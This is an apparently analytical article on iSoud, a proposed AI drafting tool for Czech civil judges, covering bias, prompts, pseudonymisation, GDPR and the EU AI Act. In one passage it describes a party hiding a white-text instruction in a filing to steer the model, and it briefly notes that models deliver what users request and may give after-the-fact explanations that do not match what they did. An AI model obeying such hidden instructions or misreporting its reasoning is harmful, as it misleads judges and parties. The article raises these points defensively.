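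Both versions are accurate and would pass a test for omissions. The first makes the borrower seem to be looking for a way out, while the second makes the lender seem to have acted too late. The court could find out whether this affects decisions by giving a group of judges the same file, half of them with each version, and comparing their rulings.

In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel draws on his experience on the bench to warn that AI may shape a judge's analysis and quietly magnify confirmation bias if the judge turns to it before reviewing the record and hearing the arguments. He advises judges to begin with issues on which they already know the answer.

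A judge could also read the filings first and use iSoud's summary only to check his or her understanding, but this would lose most of the time saved on reading.

The timing of the choice also matters. The claim and the reply exist weeks before the hearing, so a judge could upload them, read the summary and pick a provisional outcome before any witness has spoken. The judge would then hear the lender with material supporting dismissal already prepared. iSoud's developers could prevent this by unlocking the choice only after the judge confirms that the hearing is over.

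Once the judge has chosen an outcome, iSoud supplies arguments only for that outcome. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI differently: a person decides, the tool gives a second opinion that may reveal a mistake, and another person resolves any disagreement. In a modest version of this, iSoud would list the strongest objections to the chosen outcome before drafting anything in its favour. This feature would need testing too, because bad objections could unsettle a judge who was right, as the wrong ratings did in Spain.

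Some judges already decide a case first and then have AI draft the ruling, as iSoud proposes. Judge Rodriguez, who has served for more than 20 years on a federal court in Texas, sometimes does this, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). But he does it in a field he knows particularly well, and he prepares the case himself. A tool for every Czech civil judge would also be used by judges who lack that experience.

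### Reasons for either result

The final step is easiest to judge in a case that could go either way. Suppose that the acknowledgement in the loan case bears the date 14 March 2024, and that the hearing produced three pieces of evidence about the signature. All of them are invented, like the rest of the case. A drafter could use each one for either side:

| Evidence | In reasons for granting the claim | In reasons for dismissing it |
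|---|---|---|
| A handwriting expert, working from three samples, calls the signature "probably genuine" | The expert supports the lender, and nothing in the report points to forgery | The expert could not rule out forgery, and three samples are very few |
| The lender's sister says she saw the borrower sign in Prague that evening | Her account is detailed and fits the note | She is close to the lender, and nobody else was there |
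| The borrower's employer confirms that he worked in Brno until six | He could have reached Prague by nine | It is unlikely that he travelled so far after work just to sign a note |
| Result | He signed, the ten-year period applies and he must pay | The lender has not proved that he signed, so her claim is out of time |

Neither column misstates the law or the evidence, so an appellate court that looked only for gaps and contradictions might well accept either. A language model can easily write both. In the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* also describes, models argued for opposite results in real appeals that had divided the judges.

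A convincing draft is therefore very weak evidence that the chosen outcome is right. A judge who picks "dismiss" after a long day and receives the draft in the right-hand column may feel confirmed, although the draft in the left-hand column would have been just as persuasive.

The draft may also replace the judge's real reason. Perhaps the judge disbelieved the sister because she changed her story about who had brought the pen. If iSoud has only the judge's decision to dismiss the claim, it will write that the sister is not credible because she is close to the lender. The borrower wins either way, but the lender never learns the real reason and appeals against one that played no part in the decision.

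A judge who receives a finished argument loses the chance to discover while writing that it doesn't hold. This matters even though judges have always been able to write reasons for either side, and the law requires them only to justify a ruling, not to record how they reached it. How often judges change the outcome while writing is unknown. If it happens in one case in a thousand, the loss is small, but one in twenty would be serious.

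iSoud could make up for some of this by always producing both columns. The judge would have to explain why one was better, ideally in a few sentences of his or her own that the model could not write. It would take longer than reading a single draft, but it would turn the model's ability to argue anything into a help for the judge.

The court could also use closed cases to measure how well the quality of a draft indicates the right decision. iSoud would write reasons for both outcomes in each case, and judges who did not know the actual result would say which draft was sounder. If they picked the actual outcome only about half the time, judges could not rely on the quality of a draft to find the right decision.

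### The comparison with human assistants

Supporters compare iSoud with a judge's human assistant, and the comparison is partly accurate. Like iSoud, a human assistant chooses what comes first when summarising a file, and argues for one side when the judge tells them to draft a dismissal.

The comparison with a human assistant is imperfect. A good assistant who can't find a sound argument for dismissal tells the judge, but language models tend to deliver what the user requested, as speakers warned at the June conference. A human assistant may also have sat through the hearing and noticed the sister's hesitation, while iSoud has only the uploaded documents.

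iSoud also differs from a human assistant in scale. An assistant who habitually overlooks limitation defences affects the cases of one or two judges, who will learn to watch for it. The same fault in iSoud would affect every court that used it. But a court can test software on hundreds of old files and correct a fault everywhere at once, which it can't do with its assistants.

Two American judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS. If a judge's assistant runs iSoud and the judge sees only the finished draft, the judge may not know which sentences came from the model. A rule requiring assistants to mark those sentences would help.

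Such use is already common among American federal judges. Researchers at Northwestern University wrote to 502 randomly selected judges in late 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, though fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Because only 22% of the judges replied, the true share could be quite different.

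### Judicial independence and centrally written prompts

Article 82 of the Czech Constitution makes judges independent and forbids anyone to threaten their impartiality. Under Article 95, they must decide according to statutes and the international treaties that form part of Czech law. In May 2026 somebody asked the High Court in Prague, under the freedom-of-information law, about its approach to evidence that AI has generated or altered. The court replied that nobody may direct a judge's decisions through general or individual instructions, so there can be no opinions or other materials that would determine how a judge sees a case (Vrchní soud v Praze, 2026).

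This principle causes a difficulty for the court's own project. A tool like iSoud normally works from two sets of instructions. The judge gives one by choosing an outcome, and the developers write the other, the system prompt, in advance. The system prompt applies to every case, and users usually don't see it. It might contain instructions such as these:

- Write in plain Czech and keep paragraphs short.
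- List every defence that the defendant has raised.
- Prefer Supreme Court decisions from the last five years.
- Treat a signed acknowledgement of debt as genuine unless the defendant proves forgery.

The first is harmless, and the second would protect the borrower. The third could hide an older ruling that is still good law, and a judge would have trouble noticing that it was missing. The fourth puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, and if it took effect in hundreds of cases, it would work much like an instruction on how to decide them.

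Supporters can answer that a prompt binds only the software, and the judge remains free to ignore the result. Courts also use templates and commentaries without losing their independence, and the Supreme Court publishes opinions to make case law more uniform. But judges and lawyers can read those opinions and argue against them, which they can't do with a prompt they have never seen.

The High Court's reply concerned evidence, not drafting tools, so it doesn't settle whether central prompts are lawful. But if the court takes its own principle seriously, it should at least publish the prompts and every change to them, and let judges switch off the parts that concern law or evidence. Use of iSoud would also have to be voluntary in practice. Judges would have little freedom to ignore the tool if court presidents set caseloads that they could meet only by using it.

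It also matters who writes the prompts. The Ministry of Justice is itself often a defendant in Czech courts, for example when people seek compensation for proceedings that took too long. If the ministry controlled iSoud's prompts, one party in those cases would be writing instructions for the tool that summarises the other party's claim. A committee of judges would be better, though even judges have no right to tell other judges how to decide.

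### What the parties should be told

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives parties a right to a reasoned judgment and to adversarial proceedings. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), judges must therefore give reasons for their rulings and disclose the relevant documents that the court holds. No case law yet clarifies how these duties apply when judges use AI.

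AI-drafted reasons can probably satisfy the first requirement if they answer the parties' main arguments and the judge has truly adopted them. They might answer more of the arguments than a judge in a hurry would. Reasons that skipped the limitation defence would fail whether the AI drafted them or the judge wrote them alone.

The second requirement is less clear. In *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights treated a reporting judge's draft ruling as an internal working document that the parties had no right to see. By analogy, a Czech court could keep iSoud's material to itself. The analogy weakens if the model adds something from outside the file, such as a claim about how reliable handwriting analysis is, because the parties never had a chance to respond to it.

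Czech law has no specific rules on AI in the courts. Úlehlová expects that procedural law may have to change so that courts inform parties about the use of AI and give them a right to human review of an algorithm's decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar give two kinds of reason for letting parties challenge such systems: parties may catch errors, and letting them object respects them as people, even when the result stays the same.

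They also distinguish general explanations of how a system works from specific explanations of one output. For iSoud, general explanations would include its prompts and test results, which the court could publish once for everybody, and specific ones would include the summary and draft in the borrower's case. A specific explanation can be plausible without matching what the system did, so if the model is asked afterwards why it left something out, the reason it gives may not be the real one.

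A line in the ruling saying that the judge used iSoud would be easy to add, but the parties could do little with it, except perhaps quote it and complain on appeal. It would be more useful to send the parties the summary before the hearing and give them a few days to correct it. The borrower would see at once that his limitation defence was missing, and he has the strongest reason to look for it. Some parties would quarrel over the wording, so the court might limit corrections to a page. The draft reasons could stay internal, as a draft by a judge's assistant does.

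This would work only if the material still existed. According to Brejlová, the project's description provides for automatic deletion of records, so a party who complained months later might find nothing left to inspect.

Judges who disclose that they used AI also risk criticism. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) recall in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* that the public disapproved when a Dutch judge used ChatGPT in a ruling. A colleague who had used it without saying so would have attracted no criticism. If disclosure is left to each judge, those who are candid will be criticised for it, which is a good argument for one rule for all judges.

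Existing surveys suggest that many people would object to AI in court, but they mostly concerned more drastic uses of AI than iSoud. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli et al., 2026) reviews representative surveys from Germany and the Netherlands in which approval of AI in the legal system was low. In one German survey covering 71 uses of AI, people saw deciding legal cases as very risky and of little benefit to society. The paper's own survey of 488 Germans concerned legal advice from AI and AI that proposes a settlement in place of a human judge.

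According to Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, German judges in interviews welcomed the automation of routine tasks but were more critical of risk scores, and Portuguese judges in a survey saw risks in AI that helps to draft legal documents.

None of this shows what Czechs would think of a judge who decides alone and then lets a model draft the reasons. CENDAI could find out fairly cheaply by showing a representative sample the same ruling in the loan case. It would tell a random half that AI had drafted the reasons after the judge decided, then ask everyone whether they thought the borrower had received a fair hearing.

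## What happens to the case files

The loan claim contains the lender's name, address and date of birth, and other court files contain medical reports or accounts of violence at home. iSoud's makers rely mainly on pseudonymisation to protect this information. iSoud replaces identifying details before sending the text to the language model's provider, so that nobody can link it to a person without information held separately, and restores the real details afterwards. According to Brejlová's summary of the makers' description, iSoud also deletes records automatically and doesn't save the files to disk.

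The provider is still unknown, and Brejlová doesn't report where its computers are or how soon iSoud deletes the records.

### Replacing the names and putting them back

The makers have not published their method, but a system like this usually works in five steps:

1. A program under the court's control searches the text for names, addresses, birth dates and other identifiers.
2. It replaces each one with a label, such as OSOBA-1 ("PERSON-1"), and uses the same label whenever that person appears.
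3. It records in a table which label stands for whom. The table stays with the court.
4. It sends the labelled text to the provider, whose model writes the summary or argument with the labels in it.
5. It finds the labels in the model's answer and puts the real names back.

Czech makes this harder because names change their endings according to their role in the sentence. Suppose that the lender is Hana Dvořáková and the borrower is Karel Navrátil:

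| Invented sentence | Meaning | With plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Karlu Navrátilovi půjčila 200 000 Kč Hana Dvořáková. | Hana Dvořáková lent Karel Navrátil 200,000 crowns. | OSOBA-1 půjčila 200 000 Kč OSOBA-2. |
| Navrátil peníze nevrátil. | Navrátil did not return the money. | OSOBA-1 peníze nevrátil. |
| Navrátilův podpis je pravý. | Navrátil's signature is genuine. | OSOBA-1 podpis je pravý. |

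In the original Czech of the top sentence, the names' endings show who lent and who borrowed. The labels have no endings, so the model could easily read that PERSON-1 lent the money to PERSON-2, when it was the other way round. The verb does show that a woman made the loan, so labels that distinguish men from women would help here, but they wouldn't help in a dispute between two men.

The surname in the next sentence is also a Czech verb form meaning "he returned", so the program might take it for a verb and leave it in. In the last sentence the surname is a possessive adjective, which a search for the exact word "Navrátil" would miss. Endings also matter when the names are put back. If the model writes that the court orders OSOBA-1 to pay, the sentence needs "Karlu Navrátilovi", but a simple replacement would produce "Karel Navrátil". A judge would notice the bad grammar, but fixing it takes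 time.

One remedy is to replace names with other names in the same grammatical form. *MasKIT* (Mírovský, Novotná and Hladká, 2025) describes an open-source tool for Czech legal texts that can do this. The tool uses a list of twenty surnames and keeps male and female forms together, so if Nováková becomes Pospíšilová, Novák becomes Pospíšil. The model then receives ordinary Czech. But iSoud would have to recognise every form of the invented name in the answer, and could confuse it with a real name if a witness were called Pospíšil.

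In *Mask, Pseudonymise, Translate*, Vīksna and Pinnis measured how different replacements for names affect machine translation. They translated documents of the European Court of Human Rights and scored only the text around the names, on a scale where 100 means identical to the human translation. From English into Polish, the original text scored 44.9, text with asterisks for names 36.9, text with category labels 43.8 and text with matching pseudonyms 44.4. Labels lowered the score only slightly in that test, and a current language model may handle them better. But swapping the lender and the borrower would barely change a translation score, and that error could decide a lawsuit.

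### What the software misses

To test MasKIT, seven law students marked 2,372 sensitive expressions in 53 Czech legal documents, and the tool found 80% of them. The average document contained about 45 such expressions, so the tool missed about nine per document. Some of the misses, such as academic titles, were probably harmless. But the tool did not yet handle account numbers or personal identification numbers, and a personal identification number identifies someone even without a name. Only three of the 53 documents were lawsuits or appeals, the kind of text that judges would upload to iSoud.

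Anonymization has worked better on other courts' texts. In *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (2023), the best model found about 92% of the terms that needed replacing. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Stephanie Evert, a computational linguist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, reports about 99% for names, addresses and birth dates. Her team reached that figure with a model trained specifically on German local-court judgments about tenancy and traffic, and later achieved the same quality in several other areas of law.

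Applied to a document with 45 identifiers, these rates would mean:

| Share found | Identifiers missed per document | Documents with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Czech legal texts) | 9 | nearly all |
| 92% (Swiss rulings) | 3.6 | 98% |
| 99% (German tenancy and traffic judgments) | 0.45 | 36% |

The last column assumes that misses are independent, which they aren't. In Evert's evaluation, the program failed to recognise the name of a witness called Wiese, German for "meadow", throughout the judgment. If misses cluster like this, fewer documents would leak anything, but each leak would be worse. Newer models would probably find more identifiers than any of these tools did.

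Accuracy can overstate how well a program replaces sensitive expressions when it counts every word, including the many that need no replacing. *GiusBERTo* (Salierno, Bertè and colleagues, 2024) reports 97% accuracy by this measure on decisions of the Italian Court of Auditors. In the Czech test documents, which had 127,000 words and punctuation marks, a program that replaced nothing would have scored 96% if each sensitive expression was two words long.

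Replacing too much also causes problems, and more than a third of MasKIT's replacements were unnecessary. In the loan case, the limitation defence depends on the repayment date and the date of the acknowledgement. If iSoud hid those dates along with the birth dates, the model couldn't work out whether the lender sued in time. If it substituted random dates, the model would give a definite answer based on the wrong ones.

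Scans add errors that MasKIT's results don't cover, because MasKIT takes plain text. Text recognition might turn "Navrátil" into "Navrátll", which a person would read easily but a name detector might miss. A program also can't replace the names in a photographed contract until text recognition has extracted them. If an outside company's AI does the extraction, the photo leaves the court with every name and signature on it. The makers promise that only pseudonymised text reaches the language model's provider, but Brejlová doesn't report who performs the text recognition.

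The search for names can likewise take place outside the court. MasKIT's public version sends the original text to servers at Charles University, which don't store it. But a court could run this step on its own computers. *NameTag 3*, a newer version of the name-recognition software MasKIT uses, has a Czech model with only 126 million parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about half a gigabyte, which an ordinary office computer can handle.

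Evert doubts that a human check before sending would be a good safeguard. In her experience, people overlook more names than a good program does, and they pay less attention as the program gets better. An automatic check would take less work. The court's register already contains the parties' names and addresses, so iSoud could generate every grammatical form of "Navrátil" and block any text that still contained one.

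### The ministry's anonymisation software

Czech courts have experience removing personal details because they must publish many of their rulings without them. All the district, regional and high courts answered the Czech ombudsman's survey for *Zveřejňování soudních rozhodnutí v databázi Ministerstva spravedlnosti* (Veřejný ochránce práv, 2024). Courts complained about shortcomings in Coreport, the program the justice ministry had given them. Judges' assistants and other qualified staff often had to replace the personal details, which took time from their work on cases. Users of the ministry's database also objected that the courts removed so much that some rulings no longer made sense.

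The ministry has since set out to add an AI module to its anonymiser. Ministerstvo spravedlnosti ČR's *Pozvánka k účasti na předběžných tržních konzultacích*, a 2025 invitation to potential suppliers, put the value at 4.65 million crowns before tax. Under TECHNISERV's *Nabídka rozvojových požadavků ISDRA* (2026), a supplier's offer from March, the existing program would make a first pass and send the ruling to a module from another company, Conceptica. A court employee would then check the result, and the approved version would go back to the module so that it could learn from the corrections. If the module didn't respond in time, the employee would get the old program's version. TECHNISERV planned to finish by 10 April 2026, but the offer doesn't show whether it did.

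Nobody has publicly linked this software to iSoud, and they do different jobs. The anonymiser permanently removes names from typed rulings that have a fixed structure, while iSoud has to restore the names afterwards and handle whatever the parties submit. Evert warns that high accuracy on one kind of text doesn't carry over to another. A court employee approves each anonymised ruling before publication, but the description of iSoud doesn't mention anyone approving a text before it is sent out.

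### Recognising people without their names

Replacing every name correctly may still not hide who a person is. If the loan claim mentions that the borrower conducts the only brass band in a named village, anyone there could identify him.

Without using AI, a Czech website made it possible to identify people in anonymised court rulings. According to epravo.cz's *Informativní veřejné aplikace versus soukromé justiční databáze* (2025), it copied about 2.5 million records of court hearings, which at the time included the parties' names. It also collected more than 5,500 records from the Supreme Administrative Court's notice board, where short versions of rulings gave names and home addresses. Reference numbers linked these records to the full, anonymised rulings, so readers could look up what the court had written about a particular person. The data protection authority fined the operator in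 2019, and the ministry removed parties' names from the online hearing lists the following year. For iSoud, this means that reference numbers have to be removed along with names, because they are just as revealing.

AI can also identify people from the story itself. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave interview transcripts to language models that could search the web and asked them to identify the speaker. Even after names and similar details were masked, at least one of the AI attackers identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample. This is a severe test, because only one attacker has to succeed and because interviews usually reveal more about a person's life than a claim over an unpaid loan. But a divorce or medical negligence file may reveal just as much.

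An earlier study found little risk that language models would identify people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions, but predicted that the risk would grow, according to *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025). Models have improved greatly since that study, so the newer result deserves more weight, even though it doesn't concern court files.

A provider under contract has little reason to look for the borrower's name. The more likely dangers are that someone steals the texts from the provider or that a foreign authority orders the provider to hand them over.

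### Pseudonymised data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, which nobody can reasonably connect to a person. Pseudonymised data can still be connected to a person by whoever holds the table matching pseudonyms to identities. Lawyers long disagreed about whether such data are also personal for a recipient who doesn't have the table.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on its plans. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB hadn't told the shareholders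 and creditors about sharing comments with Deloitte.

The Court held that the comments were personal data for the agency, which could link them to the people who wrote them. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could reasonably identify anyone, including by combining the comments with other information. The agency had to tell people about the recipient either way, because that duty arises when it collects the data and depends on whether the data are personal for the agency. The case fell under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

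By the same reasoning, the loan file remains personal data for the Czech court no matter how well iSoud replaces the names. So the court needs a legal basis for sending the text and has to protect it. It would also have to tell the parties that such a provider receives the text, unless Czech law makes an exception.

The provider might hold no personal data from one file and the borrower's identification number from the next, because the program missed it. Since nobody knows in advance which files will still contain personal data, the court would be wise to treat them all as personal data and sign a contract that forbids the provider to train on the texts, limits who may read them and sets a date for deletion. If the provider's computers are outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad also apply.

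The authority that fined the website might be unable to inspect any of this. The GDPR gives ordinary data protection authorities no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, which very probably includes preparing a ruling. Somebody within the judiciary would have to check whether iSoud handles the case files as promised.

### What deletion covers

"Not saved to disk" presumably means iSoud keeps the uploaded files only in working memory while it processes them. Text can still end up on a disk by accident, for example in an error log. The promise of automatic deletion is harder to interpret, because "records" could mean the table of names, the output or a log of who used the system. It also may not cover the provider's own copies, since commercial providers often keep requests for a while to detect misuse unless the customer has agreed otherwise.

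The deletion period also affects how judges can work. In the loan case, the judge picks an outcome after the hearing, which may be weeks after the summary. Unless iSoud keeps the text and the table until then, the judge has to upload everything again.

The court could have the provider delete everything immediately. The court would keep the text it sent and the answer it received in its own case file, under the same access rules as the rest of the file, so that the evidence is still available if a party later complains about the summary.

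### The provider's computers or the courts' own

If the courts ran the language model themselves, the text would never leave them. They could then give the model the real names and dates, which would remove the confusion over who lent to whom and the errors in putting names back. But the files' safety would depend on the courts' own security, and a break-in there would expose more than a theft at the provider, because the courts' servers would hold complete files and the provider would have mostly labels in place of names and dates.

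The strongest models are generally available only as a service, and the models that a court can download and run itself are weaker. The difference may matter little for summarising a six-page reply and more for an argument about a disputed acknowledgement of debt.

A provider charges for the text it processes, so the cost depends on how much judges use the system, and a small trial is cheap. If the courts ran the model themselves, a capable drafting model with, say, 400 billion parameters would need about 400 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, and so a server with several specialised chips. The courts would pay for the server whether judges used it or not, and it would be mostly idle at night and at weekends. They would also need people to maintain and secure it, and the record of twenty years of work on eSpis is not encouraging.

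If the courts ran their own copy of a model, they would avoid the dependence on cloud models that Habernal criticised, and no supplier could raise the price of each request. They could also split the work, keeping family and medical cases on their own servers and sending simple debt cases to a provider. A blind test of both models on closed cases would show how much quality the courts would lose by using their own.

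## Which European and Czech rules apply

Data protection law applies to the case files wherever the language model runs. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, adds duties that depend on what an AI system is for. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and sets light requirements or none for most others. If iSoud is high-risk, its makers will have to test, document and monitor it, and the courts will have to disclose its use to the parties.

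### The high-risk category for courts

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI systems meant to be used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. In the loan case, the borrower's lawyer could use the same language model to write the reply without being covered by point 8(a), because the lawyer doesn't act for the court.

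Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system has to meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the style of a letter.
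- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for one of the assessments that Annex III covers.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, excludes from the high-risk category purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as communication between staff or pseudonymising documents.

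Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The draft also treats several modules as one system if together they influence key aspects of a decision. iSoud's pseudonymisation would be ancillary by itself, but it can't make the rest of iSoud exempt. The Commission wrote the draft for consultation, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts that interpret the Act.

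### The four tasks under the Act

| Task | Does point 8(a) cover it? | Could Article 6(3) exempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Probably, as help with interpreting the facts | Possibly, if it only guides the judge through the file |
| Legal research | Probably, if the tool selects and interprets law for a case | Possibly, for a plain search engine |
| Proposing an outcome | Yes | No |
| Writing reasons for a chosen outcome | Yes | Very unlikely |

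The uncertainty about summaries and research comes partly from the word "and" in point 8(a). A lawyer could argue that the category covers only systems that help with both interpreting *and* applying the law, which would exclude a search engine or a bare summariser. A broader reading, under which help with either is enough, protects the parties better, because a tool that misreports the facts can change the result without applying any law. The dispute matters only for a cut-down iSoud, because the full version helps with both.

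The European Commission would exempt preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A tool that listed the documents in the loan file with their dates would probably qualify. A summary of what the parties dispute is harder to exempt, because it can influence the hearing and may be used in the arguments that iSoud writes later.

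### The case for and against an exemption

iSoud's makers could argue that it produces only *podklady*, drafting material, and that Article 6(3) exempts preparatory tasks. The judge still hears the witnesses, chooses the outcome and signs the ruling. The order of steps gives them a better argument. Because the judge chooses before the model argues, the arguments can't influence the outcome. On this view, iSoud merely improves the result of a decision that a person has already made.

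The opposing argument is that choosing the outcome doesn't complete the judge's work, because the law also requires reasons. A model that generates reasons why the three-year limitation period applies to the loan, and why the note from March 2024 doesn't extend it, is applying the law to a concrete set of facts. The judge also receives the summary before choosing, so it can influence the outcome even if the later arguments can't.

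The published description of iSoud fits this second argument better. In its overview of the draft guidelines, the European Commission classes a system as high-risk if it analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the applicable law and case law, and drafts judgments or parts of them. Brejlová doesn't mention legal research, but iSoud can hardly write an argument about limitation without identifying the rule on limitation. iSoud is very probably high-risk as long as it writes arguments for the judge's chosen outcome.

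Profiling could also rule out an exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, which includes automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour. If iSoud wrote that the lender's sister was not a credible witness, an opponent could call that profiling, though it is debatable whether an argument written on request counts as an evaluation.

If the makers claimed the exemption, they would still have to register iSoud and, before launching it, document why it is exempt. The authorities could ask to see that assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration of exempt systems but kept the requirement.

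### Provider and deployer

The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority. If the High Court in Prague launched iSoud in its own name, it would be the provider, even if CENDAI or a contractor had written the code. It would also be the deployer for its own judges, while a district court that used iSoud would only be a deployer. If the ministry launched it instead, the ministry would be the provider. CENDAI could be the provider only if it can bear legal duties.

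The company that makes the language model would be a supplier. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises to give the provider the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. A court that bought ordinary access to a commercial model might not get these terms.

The provider's main duties would look roughly like this:

| Duty | What it could mean for iSoud |
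|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for ways iSoud could harm a party, such as an omitted defence, and reduce them for as long as judges use it |
| Technical documentation | Describe the model, the prompts and the tests, and keep the description up to date |
| Logging | Automatically record events such as each use and the version of the model that answered |
| Accuracy and security | Measure errors, state the results in the instructions for use, and protect the system against manipulation |
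| Human oversight | Design iSoud so that a judge can understand its limits and reject its output |

Manipulation of iSoud is a realistic danger in court. A party could use white text to hide an instruction in a filing, directing the model to present that party's evidence as convincing. The judge would not see the instruction, but iSoud might follow it. The developers should test for this before any judge uses the system.

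Logging may conflict with the makers' promise to delete records automatically. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The logs don't have to contain the lender's claim, so iSoud could delete the claim's text and keep a technical record. If the promise covers the logs, the makers will have to change that part of the design.

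Úlehlová emphasises that the people responsible for human oversight must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. A judge can easily ignore iSoud's draft, but understanding the system's limits is harder without error rates.

The Act would make some of the missing information public. Providers of AI systems for courts must enter the instructions for use, which state the system's accuracy, in a public EU database. But providers assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the AI system before launch. The Act would therefore require an evaluation of iSoud, but not the independent one needed to answer Habernal's criticisms.

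A court that deploys iSoud would have to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and make sure the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. In the loan appeal, uploading only the ruling and the appeal might not meet the data requirement, because the hearing record would be missing.

The court would also have to tell the borrower that it used a high-risk system to help decide his case, which Czech procedural law doesn't yet require. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role when a decision rests on its output. A court might answer that its decision rests on the judge's choice, so it is uncertain how much this right would help the borrower.

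Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Reiling (2025), in *Fundamental rights and Artificial Intelligence in courts in Europe*, lists what this assessment has to contain:

- how the court will use the system, and for how long
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee it
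- what the court will do if the harm occurs

For iSoud, the list of affected people should include parties without a lawyer, who may put their best defence deep in a long handwritten letter. The court should also say what it will do after discovering a systematic fault, for instance whether it will search for earlier cases with the same omission and tell those parties. The Omnibus lets the court reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

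### An early launch

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the date Úlehlová gives. The European Union has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were late. If judges started using iSoud in spring 2027, the high-risk duties would not yet apply.

iSoud would have more time to comply if it were already in service when the rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The duties normally apply to such systems only after a significant change to their design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline very probably covers courts. Without a significant design change, iSoud could therefore run for up to two years and eight months after the rules begin to apply before it had to meet them.

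The grace period could be much shorter in practice, because commercial suppliers regularly withdraw old models, and replacing the language model may well count as a significant change. A court that ran its own copy could avoid the duties until 2030 by leaving the design unchanged, but it would be using an outdated model. Building in logging and publishing accuracy figures from the start would make more sense, since the court will need both eventually.

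Some lighter duties would apply from the first day. Providers and deployers have to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, but a system launched now gets no extra time. The exception for standard editing would hardly cover a new legal argument. The mark could still disappear when a judge retypes or edits a paragraph.

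iSoud's makers might also use a regulatory sandbox, in which developers test a system under an authority's supervision before launch. EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to open one, so it might come too late for a launch "within months".

### The Czech implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in the Czech Republic, so its requirements for iSoud don't depend on a Czech law. National law still has to establish who supervises compliance and what penalties apply. Chochola (2025) mentioned a Czech bill on artificial intelligence in a weekly round-up of legal news in early October 2025. It is unclear whether Parliament has passed it since.

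Úlehlová expected the Office for Personal Data Protection and the Ministry of Justice to supervise compliance with the AI Act together. For AI in the courts, the Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a comparably independent body. A ministry is neither, and it would be a particularly poor choice if it also provided iSoud. The supervisor may not interfere with judges' decisions, but it could inspect the provider's tests and documentation.

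Each country also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined under the Act. Czech data protection law already exempts them from fines. If lawmakers did the same under the Act, the supervisor would have to rely on other measures, such as ordering the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

Úlehlová argues that introducing algorithmic tools into court decision-making would require special Czech legislation and an assessment of whether they comply with the constitution, especially if they acted autonomously. That seems right for a system that decides cases. But judges already use legal databases and dictation software without a special statute, and a drafting tool whose output they can ignore probably doesn't need one either. Legislation would still help settle when courts must disclose that they used such a tool and who is liable for its errors.

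### The ministry's policy and Microsoft Copilot

The ministry's own rules may affect iSoud sooner than the AI Act does. In September 2025, Malý described a proposed amendment to Instruction 5/2022, which governs information security in the justice sector. The amendment would add "Policy 25" on the use of AI. Under the draft, AI may assist professional judgment but not replace it, and users must verify its output. The draft also has separate rules for sensitive information and for which tools are permitted or prohibited. It was then in consultation, and its current status is unclear.

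The approved general tool is Microsoft's Copilot Chat. It had 2,842 active users in August 2025, less than a quarter of the roughly 12,700 people who work in the courts, although August is a holiday month. The ministry provides it in a secured environment and restricts some functions for security reasons. Staff can use it to process non-public information, except for "especially sensitive" information. Another 33 licences went to a trial of the premium version, which works inside programs such as Word.

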